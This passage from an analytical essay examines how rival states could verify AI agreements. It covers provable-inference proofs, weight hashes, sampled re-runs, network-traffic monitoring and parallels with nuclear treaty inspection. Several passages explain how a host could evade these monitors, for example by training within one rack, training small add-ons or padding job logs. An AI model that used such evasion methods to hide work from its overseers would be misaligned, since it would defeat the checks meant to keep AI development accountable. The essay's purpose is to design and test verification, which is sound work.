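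Cryptographers have been working on a better method. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic's researchers developed with university and industry collaborators. The developer first publishes a commitment, a file that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each answer, the developer's computer then produces a proof that the committed weights generated it. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment without learning anything about the weights. The check thus serves as an information barrier, but it needs no sealed box that either side could tamper with. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

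*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives performance figures for Llama 4 Maverick, a public model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. One high-end chip can prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Proving takes about 72 times as much chip time as running the model, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load the developers tried.

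At that speed, one chip would need 105 days to prove all $10^9$ tokens in the example. The example's model has about six times as many active parameters as Maverick, so the real figure would probably be nearer two years. A thousand chips could still do it within a day. But inspectors do not need a proof of every answer. If the host secretly used other weights for 1 percent of the answers, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them with probability

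$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

The test consists of about 980,000 requests of this length, so 300 proofs would add only about 2 percent to the computing it requires. The host would have to publish a hash of all the answers before it learned which ones the inspectors wanted. Otherwise it could rewrite the suspicious ones.

Rival governments would face several problems in using this prototype. Pogorelec reports that the system exists in three versions: the paper, a formal description verified by a proof-checking program, and the code that runs. The team does not promise that all three match, so somebody has to compare them by hand. The code that produces the proofs has not been formally checked. A mistake there should not let a false answer through, because the verifier would reject it, but it might leak information about the weights. Anthropic would also be one of the companies under inspection.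 Since the code and specification are public, a suspicious government could at least write its own verifier.

The larger limitation is that the proof would show only that the old weights still existed and had produced the test answers. A host could pass while training a copy of the same model on other hardware. An inspector in Nevada has an easier task in this respect, because the plutonium in the vessel cannot be copied.

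### Checking what else the chips did

To rule out a second, hidden job, the inspectors would have to account for all the work the chips did. One way is to have the host log every job with its inputs, outputs and a hash of the weights. The inspectors could then rerun a random sample of the jobs on a computer that both sides trust. If the host trained a model but logged the time as text generation, any outputs it invented for the log would not match when the inspectors reran those jobs.

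Repeating an AI job is easier than repeating an implosion, but the results may differ slightly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the total, and that order can depend on how many requests a chip is handling at once. Occasionally the difference changes a token, and the rest of the answer then changes too. Engineers can prevent this with software that fixes the order, though it usually slows the computation. Otherwise, inspectors have to accept answers that are very likely under the declared weights but don't match exactly, and a cheater can exploit that margin.

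The host might also exaggerate how long the honest work took. In the example, the test uses 10 percent of the chips' capacity for 556 hours. If the host added the 417 hours of training and logged all 973 hours as testing, the chips would seem to have run at 5.7 percent of capacity, which is low but not absurdly so. The inspectors would have to measure how fast the host's software normally runs and insist on an explanation for the extra time.

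This kind of check works much better at a small site than at a large one. If the host runs the test on an isolated group of chips used for nothing else, hidden training would take up 43 percent of the chip time, and five random checks would have about a 94 percent chance of landing on it at least once. In a data centre that runs 100,000 chips for a month, the same training would take up about six millionths of the chip time, and inspectors would need some 500,000 random checks for a similar chance. Lewis proposed confining subcritical experiments to one laboratory per country, and these figures are a good reason to confine evaluation in the same way. The host's other data centres would still be uncovered, like the undeclared sites in the nuclear case.

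Network traffic differs more between training and evaluation than any other measurement considered here. When several groups of chips train one model together, they must combine their proposed changes to the weights after every step. If all of the model's $10^{11}$ parameters are active and each change takes 2 bytes, each group sends at least 200 gigabytes per step. Training on a billion tokens in batches of a million takes 1,000 steps, so each group sends at least 200 terabytes in total. That is 50,000 times the size of the entire test's text, which is 4 gigabytes. An inspector could detect this difference by counting the bytes sent, without reading the data.

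A cheat who knew about the monitor could avoid it by training within a single group of chips. A rack of 72 chips could do the 417 chip-hours in about six hours, and its internal traffic is heavy during text generation too. The cheat could also train a small add-on to the model instead of all the weights, which might cut the traffic by a factor of a hundred or more. A traffic monitor can still confine any cheating to a small group of chips, where checks on sampled work have the best chance of finding it. With a cap on outgoing data, the monitor could also keep a retrained model's 200 gigabytes of weights from leaving the building while letting all the transcripts through.

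| Check | What it shows about the weights | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hash before and after | The file that the host presents has not changed | Routine, but only with a trusted computer |
| Proof for each answer | The committed weights produced the answer | Working prototype; slow |
| Re-running sampled work | The logged jobs took place as described | Possible between partners; hard to secure against a determined cheat |
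| Traffic monitoring | No training across many groups of chips, and no export of weights | Counting data is routine; no known trial between rival states |
| Sensors on the chips | The chips did no more work than the host declared | Research proposals |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is the fullest published treatment of such checks. It describes more than twenty mechanisms in six layers, so that a cheat who defeated one layer would still have to defeat the others. Some layers rely on security features inside AI chips, some on separate monitoring devices, and others on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. It also considers how to extend methods for checking training to large-scale text generation. It concludes that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI work, although many of the tools have yet to be built or tested against a serious attack.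 The limit to large-scale work is important because the hidden training in the example would need only one rack.

### What the nuclear record supports

Mauricio Baker (2023) makes the best historical case for optimism in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Baker reviewed inspection systems for three kinds of nuclear treaty and found that the strongest of each kind had no known major failures. Governments had also accepted intrusions that seem worse than those AI would require. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based, which is surely more sensitive than the location of a data centre. Each of the strongest systems grew out of a weaker one. Baker therefore recommends that governments develop ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and start with an incomplete system that they can tighten quickly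 when they have the political will.

The record is less reassuring for verifying permitted work. The test-ban system that Baker counts as a success is the International Monitoring System, which cannot detect hydronuclear tests. "No known major failures" fairly describes its performance on larger explosions, but is little evidence about the small tests at issue here. Baker also had in mind rules on training with thousands of specialised chips, where the gap between permitted and banned work is widest.

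*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states may spend billions of dollars on evading checks. By that standard, the exercises so far have been easy, because none included a host who was trying to cheat. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to test each other, METR was at Anthropic by invitation, and FlashProve ran on a model that anyone can download.

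The political proposals of November 2026 leave these matters open. Amodei's outline for legislation, which would apply to American companies, has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the most advanced work. Such a law could fix the weakness Gyges complains of by stopping companies from sending the evaluators home, but it would give a foreign government nothing to inspect. Amodei's September essay called for coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied by asking whether the industry should be regulating itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A rival government could easily see the United States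 the same way, as a country proposing to slow a race it is winning.

The British plan is international but much less specific. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. One of its four guardrails would let independent experts check whether developers are managing the risks. The others cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, and public benefit. The announcement does not say who would choose the experts or whether they could come from another country. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other governments. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead this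 effort but needs the United States and China to join.

Those two countries could test the technical checks before agreeing on any limit, and it would cost far less than a visit to Novaya Zemlya. They could use a model with public weights, so that neither would risk revealing a secret. One country would run a declared test on a single rack, toss a coin to decide whether to also train the model on the answers, and do everything it could to hide any training. The other would examine the logs, the traffic and a sample of repeated jobs, then say whether training had taken place. Then they would swap roles. An inspector who was guessing would have about a one in a thousand chance of getting ten cases right, so a few weeks of trials would show whether the checks work against a country that is trying to beat them.
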